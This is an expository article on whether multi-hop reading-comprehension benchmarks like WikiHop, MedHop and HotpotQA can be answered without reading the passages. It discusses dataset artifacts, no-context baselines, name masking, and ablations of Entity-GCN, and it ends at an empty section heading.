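# Can multi-hop reading-comprehension benchmarks be solved without reading the context?

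## Multi-hop reading tests and what removing the text can show

Multi-hop reading comprehension is a natural language processing task in which a program answers a question by combining facts from two or more passages. Large tests of it appeared from about 2017, because most questions in existing reading tests could be answered from a single sentence. The builders of the new tests wanted a high score to mean that a program had read and combined several texts. Other researchers have since checked whether it does by removing or scrambling the passages and counting how many questions the program still gets right.

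Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022) formally define the task in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*. The program receives a question and a set of passages, and an answer is correct if it follows from some group of two or more of those passages. A hop is one step in the chain that runs from passage to passage and ends at the answer. The definition also admits questions that need one hop or none, because if an answer follows from a single passage, it also follows from that passage together with any other. Benchmark builders therefore have to check separately whether a question really needs several passages.

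### The Mumbai question

*Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2017) introduced WikiHop, a test built from Wikipedia articles and a database of facts. Its sample query, (Hanging gardens of Mumbai, country, ?), consists of a thing, a property and an empty slot for the value, and comes with three passages. The passage on the gardens places them in Mumbai, with views over the Arabian Sea, but doesn't mention a country. Another describes Mumbai as the most populous city in India. The third lists countries around the Arabian Sea, including Pakistan, Iran, Somalia and India. The program must choose from a list of answers that includes these four countries. To find the correct answer, India, by reading, it has to connect the gardens to Mumbai and Mumbai to India.

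The passages together are the context, and the list of possible answers is the candidate set. Mumbai is the bridge entity, which links one fact to the next. The term comes from Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), who built another large multi-hop test. Their paper, *HotpotQA*, explains the term with the question of when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. The bridge entity is Thom Yorke, whom the question does not name. The Arabian Sea passage is a distractor, text that makes the right answer harder to find. Each HotpotQA question in the standard setting has two useful paragraphs and eight distractors.

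Unlike the Radiohead question, the Mumbai query names its own bridge entity. Anyone who knows where Mumbai is can pick India without reading a passage. Even a program without that knowledge may have learned from earlier questions that some countries are the right answer more often than others. The candidate prior is the probability that a candidate is correct given only the question and the list of candidates. When that prior favors some candidates over others, the program has a shortcut, a way to reach the answer without the reasoning the builders intended. A dataset artifact is a regularity that creates such a shortcut and comes from how the builders assembled the data.

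Inspecting questions by hand is a poor way to find artifacts. An annotator who worked through 100 WikiHop questions for Welbl and colleagues already knew the answer to only 9. But a program trained on tens of thousands of questions can pick up patterns that a person reading them one at a time would not see.

### Choosing an answer and extracting one

WikiHop is a multiple-choice test, usually scored by accuracy, the percentage of questions answered correctly. HotpotQA uses the other common format, in which the program copies a span (a continuous stretch of words) from the context, though some of its questions take a yes or no instead. The model for this format was *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a single-passage test with more than 100,000 questions on Wikipedia paragraphs.

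Span answers need more forgiving scores, and two are standard. Exact match gives a question 1 point if the output is identical to a reference answer, punctuation and articles aside, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the output's words that occur in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that occur in the output:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

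Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the program returns "monsoon trough". Exact match is 0. Without "the", the reference has four words and the program returns two of them, so precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67. If a question has several reference answers, the highest-scoring one counts. The test score is the average over all questions, including partial matches like this one, so an F1 of 60% does not mean that 60% of the answers were right.

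The effect of removing the text also depends on the question format. Without the passages, a model can still choose among the candidates in a multiple-choice question, but the answer to a span question is removed along with the text. To test SQuAD without its passages, Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, had to scatter the answers among random words. Their question-only model scored 4.0 F1, compared with 79.1 with the real text. On Who-did-What, a news test with an average of 3.5 candidate names per question, question-only models reached 41.8% and 50.0% accuracy on its two versions, compared with 67.0% and 69.1% with the passage. The contrast between the two datasets is due partly to the quality of the questions and partly to the format.

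### Chance, question by question

A no-context score is hard to interpret without knowing what random guessing would score. On a question with *n* candidates, a random guess is right with probability 1/*n*. The expected score from guessing on the whole test is the average of these probabilities, which is not the same as one divided by the average number of candidates.

On a test with two questions, one with 2 candidates and one with 38, a guesser is right half the time on the first and one time in 38 on the second, so chance accuracy is about 26%. Dividing 1 by the average number of candidates, 20, gives only 5%. The average of the reciprocals is never lower than the reciprocal of the average, and the two are equal only when all lists have the same length. When the lengths differ, the quick calculation therefore underestimates chance and makes a program's score look better by comparison.

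Candidate lists in WikiHop's training set run from 2 to 79 entries, with a mean of 19.8 and a median of 14. One divided by 19.8 is about 5%, but Welbl and colleagues found that random guessing scored 11.5% on the test set. Measured against the 5% figure, a program that had learned nothing would seem to get twice the score expected by chance. By the same rule, chance on Who-did-What is at least 29%, so a question-only score of 41.8% is much less striking than it first appears.

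### What follows from an ablation

An ablation removes or replaces part of a model or its input and records the change in score. *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2019) explains what ablating the input can show about a reading test. Let *f* be a model, *x* a question with its context, *y* the right answer, and σ an operation that removes something from the input. If *f*(*x*) = *y* and *f*(σ(*x*)) = *y*, the question can be solved without whatever σ removed. One such model is enough to show this, because the conclusion is about the question. A model's failure on σ(*x*) shows much less, because another model might have succeeded.

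If a model keeps its score when the passages are removed, it did not need them to get that score. This holds for scores well above chance over many questions, but a single right answer between two options could be luck.

A low score after removal is harder to interpret. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows why with a constructed example from natural language inference, where a program decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. In the most extreme version, the correct label depends only on a code word in each sentence. Code word A in the premise with B in the hypothesis means "entailment", A with F means "contradiction", A with D means "neutral", and so on through nine combinations. Neither code word alone predicts the label, so a program that sees only one sentence can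 do no better than chance. Given both sentences, it can label every pair correctly without understanding either. Similarly, a multi-hop test on which no-context models score at chance could still have shortcuts in the passages, such as questions that can be answered from one paragraph.

### Removing text from a trained model, or training again without it

Researchers can remove the text in two ways, which measure different things. They can train a model on complete examples and delete the passages only at test time. Or they can follow the recipe Feng and colleagues describe for a partial-input baseline, which is to choose the part of the input to keep, cut both the training and test sets down to that part, train a new model from scratch, and test it. If they keep only the question and the candidate answers, the result is a no-context baseline.

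The choice can change the result completely. Sugawara and colleagues cut the HotpotQA context into short segments, shuffled them, and gave the shuffled text to BERT-large, a language model from Google. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) ran the equivalent test on photographs, replacing a random 90% of each image's pixels with a constant value.

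| Training input | Test input | Sugawara and colleagues: HotpotQA, F1 | Hooker and colleagues: ImageNet, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 63.6 | 76.68% |
| Intact | Reduced | 23.6 | 0.5% |
| Reduced | Reduced | 46.1 | 63.53% |

The bottom row shows that word order is not close to essential for HotpotQA and that a photograph with a tenth of its pixels is still useful, although the middle row alone would suggest otherwise. Much of the drop in the middle row occurred because neither model had seen anything like the altered input in training. Deleting text from a trained model's input therefore both removes information and makes the input unfamiliar, and the score alone cannot separate the two effects.

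Retraining a model without the context avoids testing it on a kind of input it has never seen, but the experiment then tests a different model. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) objects that findings about the retrained model may not hold for the original. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, add that retraining fits the new model to whatever information is left, including information the original never used. As a compromise for work on explaining models, they propose freezing the original network and retraining only its final classifying layer. Testing a different model is not a drawback if the claim is about the reading test itself. A retrained no-context model measures how much of the answer can be recovered from the question and the candidates, but not how much a model trained with the context relies on them.

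### Permits, does, could do

Three questions are easy to confuse. The first is how high a program can score on the benchmark without the passages. The second is what a particular model does when it has them. The third is what that model could do if the shortcut were removed and it had to read.

Retrained baselines can show whether a benchmark is solvable without the relevant text, but not whether a model given that text ignores it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, using a thought experiment. A person learning a task from examples that give away the answers has to cheat if the relevant text is removed, but may well learn the task properly if it is present. To test which of these cases a trained model resembled, they rewrote the context of 600 natural language inference examples so that the correct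 label changed, while leaving the half that gave away the answer unchanged. The model got between 75% and 90% of the rewritten examples right for seven of the eight kinds of label change, but only 42% when a neutral pair became an entailment. Because of that exception, the title's claim that models don't ignore context is slightly too strong.

In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automatically replaced one part of the input with the same part of another, randomly chosen example and counted how often the model changed its answer. On three single-passage reading tests, models changed more than 95% of their answers, even though models given only part of the input scored 32 to 71 points higher on those tests than always choosing the most common answer would. On MNLI, a large inference test, the models they trained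 changed only 47% to 82% of their answers. So models rely on the available shortcuts in some benchmarks but mostly not in others. Even a high rate of changed answers doesn't show comprehension, because, as the paper concedes, a model that only matches words between question and passage would also change its answers after a random swap.

In the same experiments, T5-large, another Google language model, changed its answer on 71.5% of the swapped MNLI examples. After training that included swapped examples with the correct label, it changed its answer on 99.7% of them, and its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The model was already capable of using the premise, but its original training did not reward this enough.

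### Words with and without their context

Deleting passages is the bluntest ablation. A subtler one keeps the words but removes what the surrounding text adds to them. It depends on how neural networks represent language. A network works on numbers, so it first converts each word into a vector, a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that have similar uses.

Older systems such as GloVe give each word a single context-free vector, which is the same wherever the word occurs. *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018), which introduced a system named ELMo, illustrates the limitation with the word "play", whose nearest neighbours in GloVe are a mix that includes "playing", "game", "players" and "football". ELMo instead computes a separate vector, called a contextual embedding, for each occurrence of a word. For "play" in a sentence about baseball, the nearest match was another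 sentence about sport, and for "play" in a sentence about Broadway it was one about actors and their roles. *Contextual Word Representations* (2019) explains that such a system starts from context-free vectors and passes them through a network that blends in the words to the left and right. In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018), replacing GloVe vectors with contextual ones in controlled comparisons improved results by 13% to 25% in relative terms on most tasks.

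In the Mumbai example, "India" has the same context-free vector in the passage about the city and the passage about the sea. Its contextual embedding can differ between the two, and can carry some information that one of the sentences is about where Mumbai is. Replacing contextual embeddings with context-free vectors removes that information but keeps every name. How much a model loses depends on its later layers. Many networks begin by mixing each word's vector with those of its neighbours, which can recover from GloVe part of what ELMo would have supplied.

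## WikiHop's own checks: document cues, frequent answers and masked names

Welbl and colleagues, who built WikiHop, looked for shortcuts in their data and published the scores of simple programs that exploit them. Two of these programs did well without reading the passages. The team traced one shortcut to the search that selected the passages, and the other to source data in which some answers were much more common than others. They tried to remove both by discarding questions and hiding the candidates' names. They ran similar checks on MedHop, a smaller companion test about drug interactions.

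### From database facts to questions

Both tests start from a knowledge base, a database that stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object. Leaving out the object of the triple (Hanging gardens of Mumbai, country, India) gives the Mumbai query, with India as the answer. The builders then used a single search to find both the passages and the wrong candidate answers.

The search runs through a graph that links documents to the entities (people, places and things in the knowledge base) they mention. It starts at the subject of the query and moves breadth-first, visiting everything one link away before anything two links away. It looks for entities of the right type, meaning those that are the object of the same relation somewhere in the knowledge base. For the relation "country", France and Russia both qualify. If the query has several correct answers, the builders keep only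 one as a target.

The candidates are the entities of the right type that the search reaches, and the context is the set of documents on the way to them. The context therefore includes chains of documents that lead to wrong candidates. Without those chains, a program could answer a "country" query by finding the only country in the text. If the search does not reach the correct answer, the builders drop the question.

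WikiHop takes its facts from the Wikidata database, and its documents are the first paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Each entity links only to its own article, so the search follows hyperlinks from the subject's article, in chains of at most three articles. The builders had already removed every question whose answer appeared in the subject's article.

MedHop takes its facts from DrugBank, a drug database, and its documents from abstracts of medical research papers. Its only relation is "interacts with". In one example, the task is to find the drug that interacts with leuprolide. One abstract reports that a protein blocks an effect of leuprolide, and another describes the drug triptorelin as a strong activator of the same protein, so triptorelin is the answer. MedHop has only 1,620 training questions and 546 test questions, compared with 43,738 and 2,451 in WikiHop.

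The search guarantees that a path of links connects the subject to the answer, but not that the text along the path supports the answer or that a program has to follow the path to find it.

### Documents that point to an answer

Some Wikipedia articles lie on many paths. A search that starts from a British person or place often passes through the article on England or London, and the correct answer is then often the United Kingdom. Of the 527,773 training questions the procedure first produced, 54,005 (about one in ten) had the article on England in their context and the United Kingdom as their answer. Another 40,141 had the article on species in their context and "taxon" as their answer.

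To measure the effect, Welbl and colleagues defined cooccurrence(*d*, *c*) as the number of training questions that include document *d* and have *c* as the correct answer. Their document-cue baseline then applies this rule, where *C* is the candidate set and *S* is the set of documents supplied with the question:

prediction = argmax over *c* in *C* of [ max over *d* in *S* of cooccurrence(*d*, *c*) ]

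The rule ignores the query and picks the candidate that has the highest count with any single document supplied with the question. Suppose a question comes with the article on London, and the United Kingdom is a candidate. The count for that pair is 21,920, so the rule picks the United Kingdom unless another candidate has a higher count.

This rule answered 74.6% of the questions correctly. A person who read the documents for 100 questions from the finished test got 74%.

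The builders then discarded every question with at least one document-candidate pair whose count was above 20. This cut the training set by 92%, from 527,773 questions to 43,738, and lowered the document-cue rule's score to 36.7%, still more than three times the 11.5% from random guessing. Counts can still differ below the limit, and because the rule only ranks candidates, it places one with a count of 5 above one with a count of 0. Some of the remaining success may also rest on fair evidence, since an article about Mumbai makes India a more likely answer.

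A no-context baseline cannot use this shortcut, because the rule depends on which documents came with the question, even though it doesn't use their text.

### The most frequent answer

The majority-candidate baseline doesn't use the documents. For each query, it selects the candidate that was most often the correct answer to training questions with the same relation, which is about the simplest way to estimate the candidate prior.

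Welbl and colleagues anticipated this problem. In the data they started from, the answer to most "country" queries was the United States. They left out articles about the United States and allowed no answer to make up more than 0.1% of the dataset. This filtering discarded nine-tenths of the questions but lowered the majority-candidate baseline's score on WikiHop by only 2.4 points, from 41.2% to 38.8%.

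The limit probably failed because it applies to the whole dataset, while the baseline compares only the candidates for one question. Typically, many of those candidates are entities that the search happened to reach and that were rarely or never the answer in training. A candidate that was correct 30 times stands out from them, even though 30 questions are less than 0.1% of the training set.

The best reading model that Welbl and colleagues tested was BiDAF, a 2016 neural network designed for single passages. It scored 42.9% when they joined all the documents for a question into one long text, only 4.1 points more than a program that read nothing. The comparison slightly disadvantages BiDAF, which copies its answer from the text and isn't given the candidate list.

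Human checking of the questions did not remove this shortcut. Crowd workers judged part of the WikiHop test set, and questions were kept as a validated set if at least two of three workers agreed that the answer followed from the documents and that finding it took more than one document. The majority-candidate baseline scored 44.2% on this validated set, higher than on the full test set. People can confirm that the documents support an answer without noticing that it is also the most common answer on the list.

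On MedHop, the majority-candidate baseline scored 58.4%, more than any other system in the original experiments, including BiDAF at 47.8%. Aspirin interacts with 743 other drugs in the database and isotretinoin with only 34, so a program can do well by always choosing the candidate with the most known interactions. MedHop was too small for the builders to filter. *Explore, Propose, and Assemble* (Jiang, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) reported a new best test score of 60.3%, using a system that selects chains of documents and combines their evidence. That was 1.9 points above the baseline, or about 10 of the 546 questions.

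### Replacing names with placeholders

Masking hides the candidates' names without discarding any questions. The idea goes back to *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, in which Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) built about a million fill-in-the-blank questions from articles on the CNN and Daily Mail news websites. Both sites add bullet-point summaries to their stories, and deleting one name from a summary point gives a question about the article.

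Their worry was that a program could fill the blank from general statistics. One Daily Mail headline becomes the query "Could Saccharin help beat X?", and a simple model of word sequences trained on the newspaper would answer "cancer" whatever the article says. To prevent this, they processed each article and its question in three steps:

1. A program for coreference, the task of working out which expressions refer to the same thing, groups the mentions of each entity.
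2. An arbitrary marker such as "ent212" replaces every mention in a group.
3. The markers are shuffled each time a model receives the example, so "ent212" may be a television presenter once and a city the next time.

Hermann and colleagues concluded that a model could now answer only by using the article, and that scores on their data "truly" measured reading comprehension. The evidence supports the first conclusion much better than the second. By their own count, the most frequent marker in an article was the correct answer to 30.5% of the CNN questions and 25.6% of the Daily Mail questions, although an article contains about 26 different entities on average. Counting markers uses the article but involves no comprehension. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, checked 100 CNN questions by hand and found only 2 that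 required several sentences.

Welbl and colleagues made masked versions of WikiHop and MedHop, replacing the candidate answers with placeholders from a set of 100. In the Mumbai example, a sentence becomes "Mumbai is the most populous city in MASK7". MASK7 replaces India throughout that example, but India usually gets a different placeholder in the next. Unlike in the news data, only the candidates are masked, so "Mumbai" stays readable.

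| System | WikiHop, real names | WikiHop, masked | MedHop, real names | MedHop, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 11.5% | 12.2% | 13.9% | 14.1% |
| Majority candidate | 38.8% | 12.0% | 58.4% | 10.4% |
| Document cue | 36.7% | 7.4% | 44.9% | 15.2% |
| FastQA | 25.7% | 35.8% | 23.1% | 31.3% |
| BiDAF | 42.9% | 54.5% | 47.8% | 33.7% |

Masking reduced the majority-candidate baseline to chance on both tests, and the document-cue rule to chance or below. This drop is unavoidable, because knowing that MASK7 was often correct in training is useless if MASK7 now stands for something else. No other model can beat chance without the passages either, because nothing in a list of random placeholders makes one candidate more likely than another. Masked WikiHop therefore can't be solved without the context, although the passages may still contain shortcuts.

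### Why BiDAF rose on one test and fell on the other

Masking raised BiDAF's score on WikiHop by 11.6 points and that of FastQA, a simpler neural reader, by 10.1. Removing information alone should not improve a model's score, so masking probably has some other effect too.

The gain comes largely from the answer format. BiDAF and FastQA have to copy the answer exactly from the text. With real names, the answer may be as long as "institute of electrical and electronics engineers", and one missing word makes it wrong. In the masked version, every answer is a single word from a set of 100. The placeholders also mark the candidates in the text. BiDAF doesn't receive the candidate list, but once it has learned to recognize placeholders, it can ignore everything else.

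On MedHop, BiDAF lost 14.1 points when the drug names were masked. Welbl and colleagues point out that each drug name was already a single word, so masking did not make the answers shorter. But it did prevent models from using how often each drug was the answer, which was the strongest clue in the dataset.

FastQA fits this explanation less well, since it gained 8.2 points on MedHop. With real names it scored far below the majority-candidate baseline, so it had probably learned little about which drugs were common answers, and masking the names would have removed little that it used. The placeholders would still have helped it tell the candidates from the other technical terms in the abstracts.

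Each change in the table therefore combines a loss and a gain. BiDAF's 14.1-point drop on MedHop may understate how much it relied on frequent answers, because the placeholders may have offset part of the loss. BiDAF may also have used such clues on WikiHop, even though its score rose there.

### Help from the placeholders

Masking names produced a large gain on a different test, Who-did-What, the news test with a short list of people's names for each question. In *Emergent Predication Structure in Hidden State Vectors of Neural Readers* (2016), Wang, Onishi and colleagues tested the Stanford Reader, a neural network that Chen and colleagues had developed for the CNN data. It scored 45.8% with the real names and 64.5% with markers in their place.

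They then kept the names and supplied the positions separately. Who-did-What questions have at most five candidates, so they added five numbers to the vector of every word in the passage, one per candidate. Each number is 1 if the word belongs to that candidate and 0 otherwise. A slightly simplified reader with this extra input scored 64.4%, almost the same as the Stanford Reader with masked names, so the improvement didn't require hiding the names. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the value of the positions, because the new reader also had only five possible outputs to learn, while the original had to learn one for each name.

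Masking can also show a model which names refer to the same entity. In *Question Answering by Reasoning Across Documents with Graph Convolutional Networks*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2018) explain that WikiHop's builders used Wikipedia's links to assign the placeholders, so "US" and "United States" get the same one. With real names, a model has to work out that both refer to one country, and recognizing the same entity in two documents is part of what a multi-hop test measures. De Cao and colleagues found that their own model, Entity-GCN, also scored higher on masked text.

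Cao, Fang and Tao (2019), in *BAG*, compared four models on both versions of WikiHop, using half of the public validation set. All four did better with masked names:

| Model | Real names | Masked | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastQA | 38.5% | 48.3% | 9.8 |
| BiDAF | 45.2% | 57.5% | 12.3 |
| Entity-GCN | 63.1% | 68.1% | 5.0 |
| BAG | 65.7% | 68.9% | 3.2 |

FastQA and BiDAF copy their answers from the text. Entity-GCN and BAG first locate every mention of each candidate and then choose among the candidates. For these two models, the placeholders add little information about positions, which may be why they gained less.

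The placeholders helped most when Welbl and colleagues gave the models only the gold chain, the documents on the path from the subject to the correct answer. On MedHop, this raised BiDAF's score from 47.8% to 86.4% with real names and from 33.7% to 99.3% with masked ones. A MedHop abstract tends to discuss a single candidate drug, so removing the irrelevant documents also removes most or all of the wrong answers. A model that has learned to copy whatever looks like a placeholder will then nearly always be right, so the 99.3% is almost no evidence that BiDAF understood how the drugs interact.

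Masking can make questions harder for people too. Chen and colleagues found that 8 of their 100 CNN questions had serious coreference errors, where one marker covered different things or one thing had several markers. They judged another 17 too ambiguous or too hard for a person to answer with confidence, which they attributed partly to the missing names. They thought these two groups made it hard for a model to score much above 75%.

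The choice of marker can affect the score. Chen and colleagues replaced the arbitrary marker numbers in each example with numbers in order of appearance, so the first entity was always number 1, the second number 2 and so on. Their network's accuracy rose from 72.7% to 73.6% on CNN and from 76.0% to 76.6% on Daily Mail.

### Filtering instead of masking

Onishi, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Who did What*, kept the names and removed easy questions. They wrote four simple baselines. Two chose the first or the most frequently mentioned person in the passage, and the other two relied on how common a surname was or how well a name fitted the words around the blank. They then looked for the largest set of questions on which none of the four did better than chance.

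Before the filtering, the baselines scored between 43% and 61%. Afterwards they scored 32% or 33%, about the same as random guessing (32%). The filtering removed 49.9% of the questions. People could still answer 84% of a sample. Programs could still use prior information about the people named.

But a filter removes only the shortcuts its designers thought of. Kaushik and Lipton's question-only models later beat chance on both versions of Who-did-What. WikiHop's filter was also limited, as it halved the score of the document-cue rule but barely affected the majority-candidate baseline. Masking blocks every shortcut that depends on a candidate's name, including undiscovered ones.

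### How many questions need several documents

Neither method ensures that a question requires more than one passage. To check this, Welbl and colleagues showed crowd workers a fact from WikiHop and the chain of documents that led to it. Three workers judged each question. Where a majority agreed, they judged that the fact followed from the documents in 59.8% of cases, was likely in 14.2%, and did not follow in 25.9%.

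Among the questions whose answer followed or was likely, the majority of workers judged that one document was enough for 44.1% and that several were necessary for 55.9%. Together, these figures suggest that only about 41% of WikiHop questions have an answer that is supported by the documents and requires more than one of them. The estimate is rough because the workers agreed only moderately more often than expected by chance.

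WikiHop's builders had expected fewer single-document questions, having counted only 9 in their inspection of 100 examples. The difference seems to come from what counts as stating the answer. One query asks for the citizenship of Witold Cichy. The first document describes him as a Polish footballer born in a certain town, and the second places that town in southern Poland. A person can answer from the word "Polish" in the first document, but the search needed both documents because only the second contains the word "Poland".

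Welbl and colleagues offer one experiment as evidence of multi-hop reading. Using the masked data, they deleted every document that did not mention a candidate. In the Mumbai question, this removes the article on the gardens, the only one that connects them to Mumbai. All the candidates are still in the text, so a model that only looks at the sentences around them should lose nothing. BiDAF's accuracy fell from 54.5% to 44.6% on WikiHop and from 33.7% to 30.4% on MedHop, and Welbl and colleagues concluded that it was using information from several documents. FastQA improved slightly on WikiHop, from 35.8% to 38.0%, which gives no sign that it was using information from several documents.

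The conclusion about BiDAF is plausible, but the deleted documents contain clues as well as links. The article that calls Cichy a Polish footballer, for example, is almost enough to answer the question by itself, yet it would be deleted because it doesn't mention Poland. If BiDAF's drop came from broken chains, it should be largest on the validated questions, which workers had agreed required several documents. But BiDAF lost only 2.1 points on those questions, from 59.8% to 57.7%, compared with 9.9 points on the full test set.

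Jiang and colleagues later scored their models separately on the multiple-document and single-document questions in the development set, counting only those whose answer followed from the documents. Their full system got 73.5% of the multiple-document questions and 72.9% of the single-document ones right, while their BiDAF baseline got 62.8% and 63.1%. They interpret this as evidence that their system adapts to questions with different demands. But if the multiple-document questions required an extra step, one would expect at least the weaker model to score lower on them. The similar scores could also arise if both models often used clues that work equally well on either kind of question, or if the workers' labels were too unreliable to separate the two.

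## Entity-GCN with context-free word vectors

Masking hides the candidates' names but leaves the surrounding sentences readable. De Cao and colleagues also tested the reverse on WikiHop, keeping the names and hiding the sentences by replacing the contextual embeddings in their model, Entity-GCN, with context-free vectors. The model still answered 59.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 65.1% with contextual embeddings. When the names were masked, the same change reduced its score from 70.4% to 11.1%.

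### A graph of mentions

Entity-GCN is a graph neural network, a model that works on a set of linked nodes instead of a sequence of words. Each node is one mention of a candidate answer or of the query's subject, so a candidate country mentioned in two passages has at least two nodes. The program finds mentions by matching the name exactly. In unmasked text, a separate coreference system adds pronouns and other expressions that refer to the same entity.

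Four types of edge link the nodes:

- Same-document edges join mentions that occur in one document.
- Match edges join mentions with identical names, whether in one document or in two.
- Coreference edges join mentions that the coreference system assigns to the same entity.
- Complement edges join every pair of nodes that has no other link.

In the Mumbai question, same-document edges join Pakistan, Iran, Somalia and India in the passage on the Arabian Sea, and a match edge joins the two mentions of India. Mumbai has no node, because it is neither the subject nor a candidate. Exact matching would probably miss the gardens too, since they appear in their passage as "The Hanging Gardens, in Mumbai". The graph therefore has no path from the gardens through Mumbai to India. The model can make that connection only by comparing the query, which mentions Mumbai, with the contextual embedding of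 India.

### From word vectors to an answer

Each mention starts with a vector from ELMo that reflects the surrounding sentence. De Cao and colleagues froze ELMo, so training never changes it, and no other trained part of the model processes the documents. They did this for speed. On one graphics card, Entity-GCN handled 57.8 sets of documents per second, compared with 12.5 for a small version of BiDAF. This design also means that the passages' wording affects the answer almost entirely through the frozen vectors.

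A small network merges each mention's vector with a vector *q* for the query. The nodes then exchange messages in three rounds. Let *h*ᵢ be the current vector of node *i*, *N*ᵢ the set of its neighbours, and *R*ᵢⱼ the types of edge between nodes *i* and *j*. In each round, the model computes:

*u*ᵢ = *f*ₛ(*h*ᵢ) + (1/|*N*ᵢ|) × [ sum over *j* in *N*ᵢ and *r* in *R*ᵢⱼ of *f*ᵣ(*h*ⱼ) ]

*a*ᵢ = σ( *f*ₐ([*u*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ]) )

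new *h*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ ⊙ tanh(*u*ᵢ) + (1 − *a*ᵢ) ⊙ *h*ᵢ

The update *u*ᵢ combines the node's own vector with the messages from its neighbours. Each edge type has its own learned function *f*ᵣ, so messages along match edges and same-document edges can have different effects. The gate *a*ᵢ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the old vector the update replaces. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. For example, if an entry is 0.2 in the old vector, 0.8 in tanh(*u*ᵢ) and 0.25 in the gate, the new entry is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35.

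Complement edges connect every pair of nodes that no other edge connects, so each node receives a message from every other node in the first round. The three rounds therefore don't correspond to three steps from passage to passage.

After the last round, the model scores each candidate *c* by its best mention:

P(*c*) ∝ exp( max over *i* in *M*(*c*) of *f*ₒ([*q*, *h*ᵢ]) )

Here *M*(*c*) is the set of nodes that mention *c*, and *f*ₒ is a small scoring network. The candidate with the highest probability is the model's answer.

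### Replacing ELMo with GloVe

For the ablation, De Cao and colleagues used GloVe instead of ELMo for both the query and the mentions, and trained the model again. They also trained versions in which the nodes exchange no messages. These are the scores of single models on the public validation set:

| Version | What it receives from the passages | Real names | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo with graph | Wording around each mention, repeated names, which names share a document | 65.1% | 70.4% |
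| ELMo without graph | Wording around each mention | 62.4% | 63.2% |
| GloVe with graph | Repeated names, which names share a document | 59.2% | 11.1% |
| GloVe without graph | Almost nothing | 51.2% | 11.6% |

In the GloVe version without the graph, every exact mention of a candidate has the same vector and therefore the same score. The number of mentions and the passages they occur in make no difference. The passages can add information only through the alternative expressions from the coreference system, so 51.2% is close to a no-context score.

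With the graph in place, the GloVe model still has some information from the context, such as that India occurs in two passages and shares one of them with Pakistan, but none about what either passage says. De Cao and colleagues' description of the experiment as answering "without reading the context at all" is therefore true only of the wording. The coreference edges also let in a little of the wording, because the system that produces them takes the text as input. They probably matter little, since the ELMo model lost only 0.3 points without them.

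In the masked data, GloVe has no vector for a placeholder such as MASK7, so every candidate gets the same unknown-word vector. The candidates then differ only in their links. With only these to tell candidates apart, the model does no better than random guessing, so the links are useful only in combination with the names.

The wording thus adds about 6 points when the names are visible and about 59 when they are masked. The gap is so large because either the names or the wording is enough to answer many questions, so removing the wording lowers accuracy only slightly while the names remain. A model can reach 59.2% on the benchmark without the sentences, but the same design can use them when the names are no help, reaching 70.4%.

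Neither score shows what the ordinary ELMo model does when it has both the wording and the names. It could be using the wording to answer the same questions that the GloVe model answers from the names. The 5.9-point difference is also a net figure, so the ELMo model may get many more questions right that the GloVe model misses, and miss others that the GloVe model gets right.

Replacing ELMo with GloVe changes more than the use of context. ELMo builds its vectors from characters, so it can represent rare names that GloVe lacks, which may account for part of the 5.9-point difference. The ELMo vectors in this model join three layers, the lowest of which is context-free. Using only that layer would have been a cleaner test.

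### What the graph adds without the wording

The graph raised the GloVe model's score from 51.2% to 59.2%. In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) obtained a slightly higher score, 59.7%, with a no-context baseline. The 8-point gain therefore need not come from the passages. Exchanging messages also lets the model compare the candidates with one another, which requires only the candidate list.

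Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, examined which messages the GloVe version uses. They trained a small classifier to decide, for every edge in every round, whether the model could do without its message. They replaced each discarded message with a fixed learned vector, so that the number of neighbours stayed the same. With only 27% of the messages kept, the model's accuracy was still within 0.4% of the original.

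Complement edges, which join mentions that share neither a name nor a document, made up 73.5% of the graph. In the first round, the classifier kept more of them than of all the other types combined, but it kept none in later rounds. Schlichtkrull and colleagues suggest that the model uses these edges for an initial pooling of context. This version has no access to the wording, so it can pool mostly the other names in the graph. That is consistent with the model comparing candidates, but doesn't prove that it does.

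They also checked whether the remaining edges connected the model's answer to the subject of the query. The edges did in 72.1% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the average candidate. If the network simply traced a chain from the subject to the answer, one would expect a larger difference. But a model that checks and rejects the wrong candidates would also need links to them.

Dropping all the first-round messages from the trained model reduced its accuracy by 26%. Training a GloVe model without a graph reduced accuracy by only 8.0 points. As with the shuffled HotpotQA text, removing something from a trained model lowers accuracy more than training without it, so the 26% is an overestimate of how much the graph helps solve the benchmark.

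### The same comparison in other models

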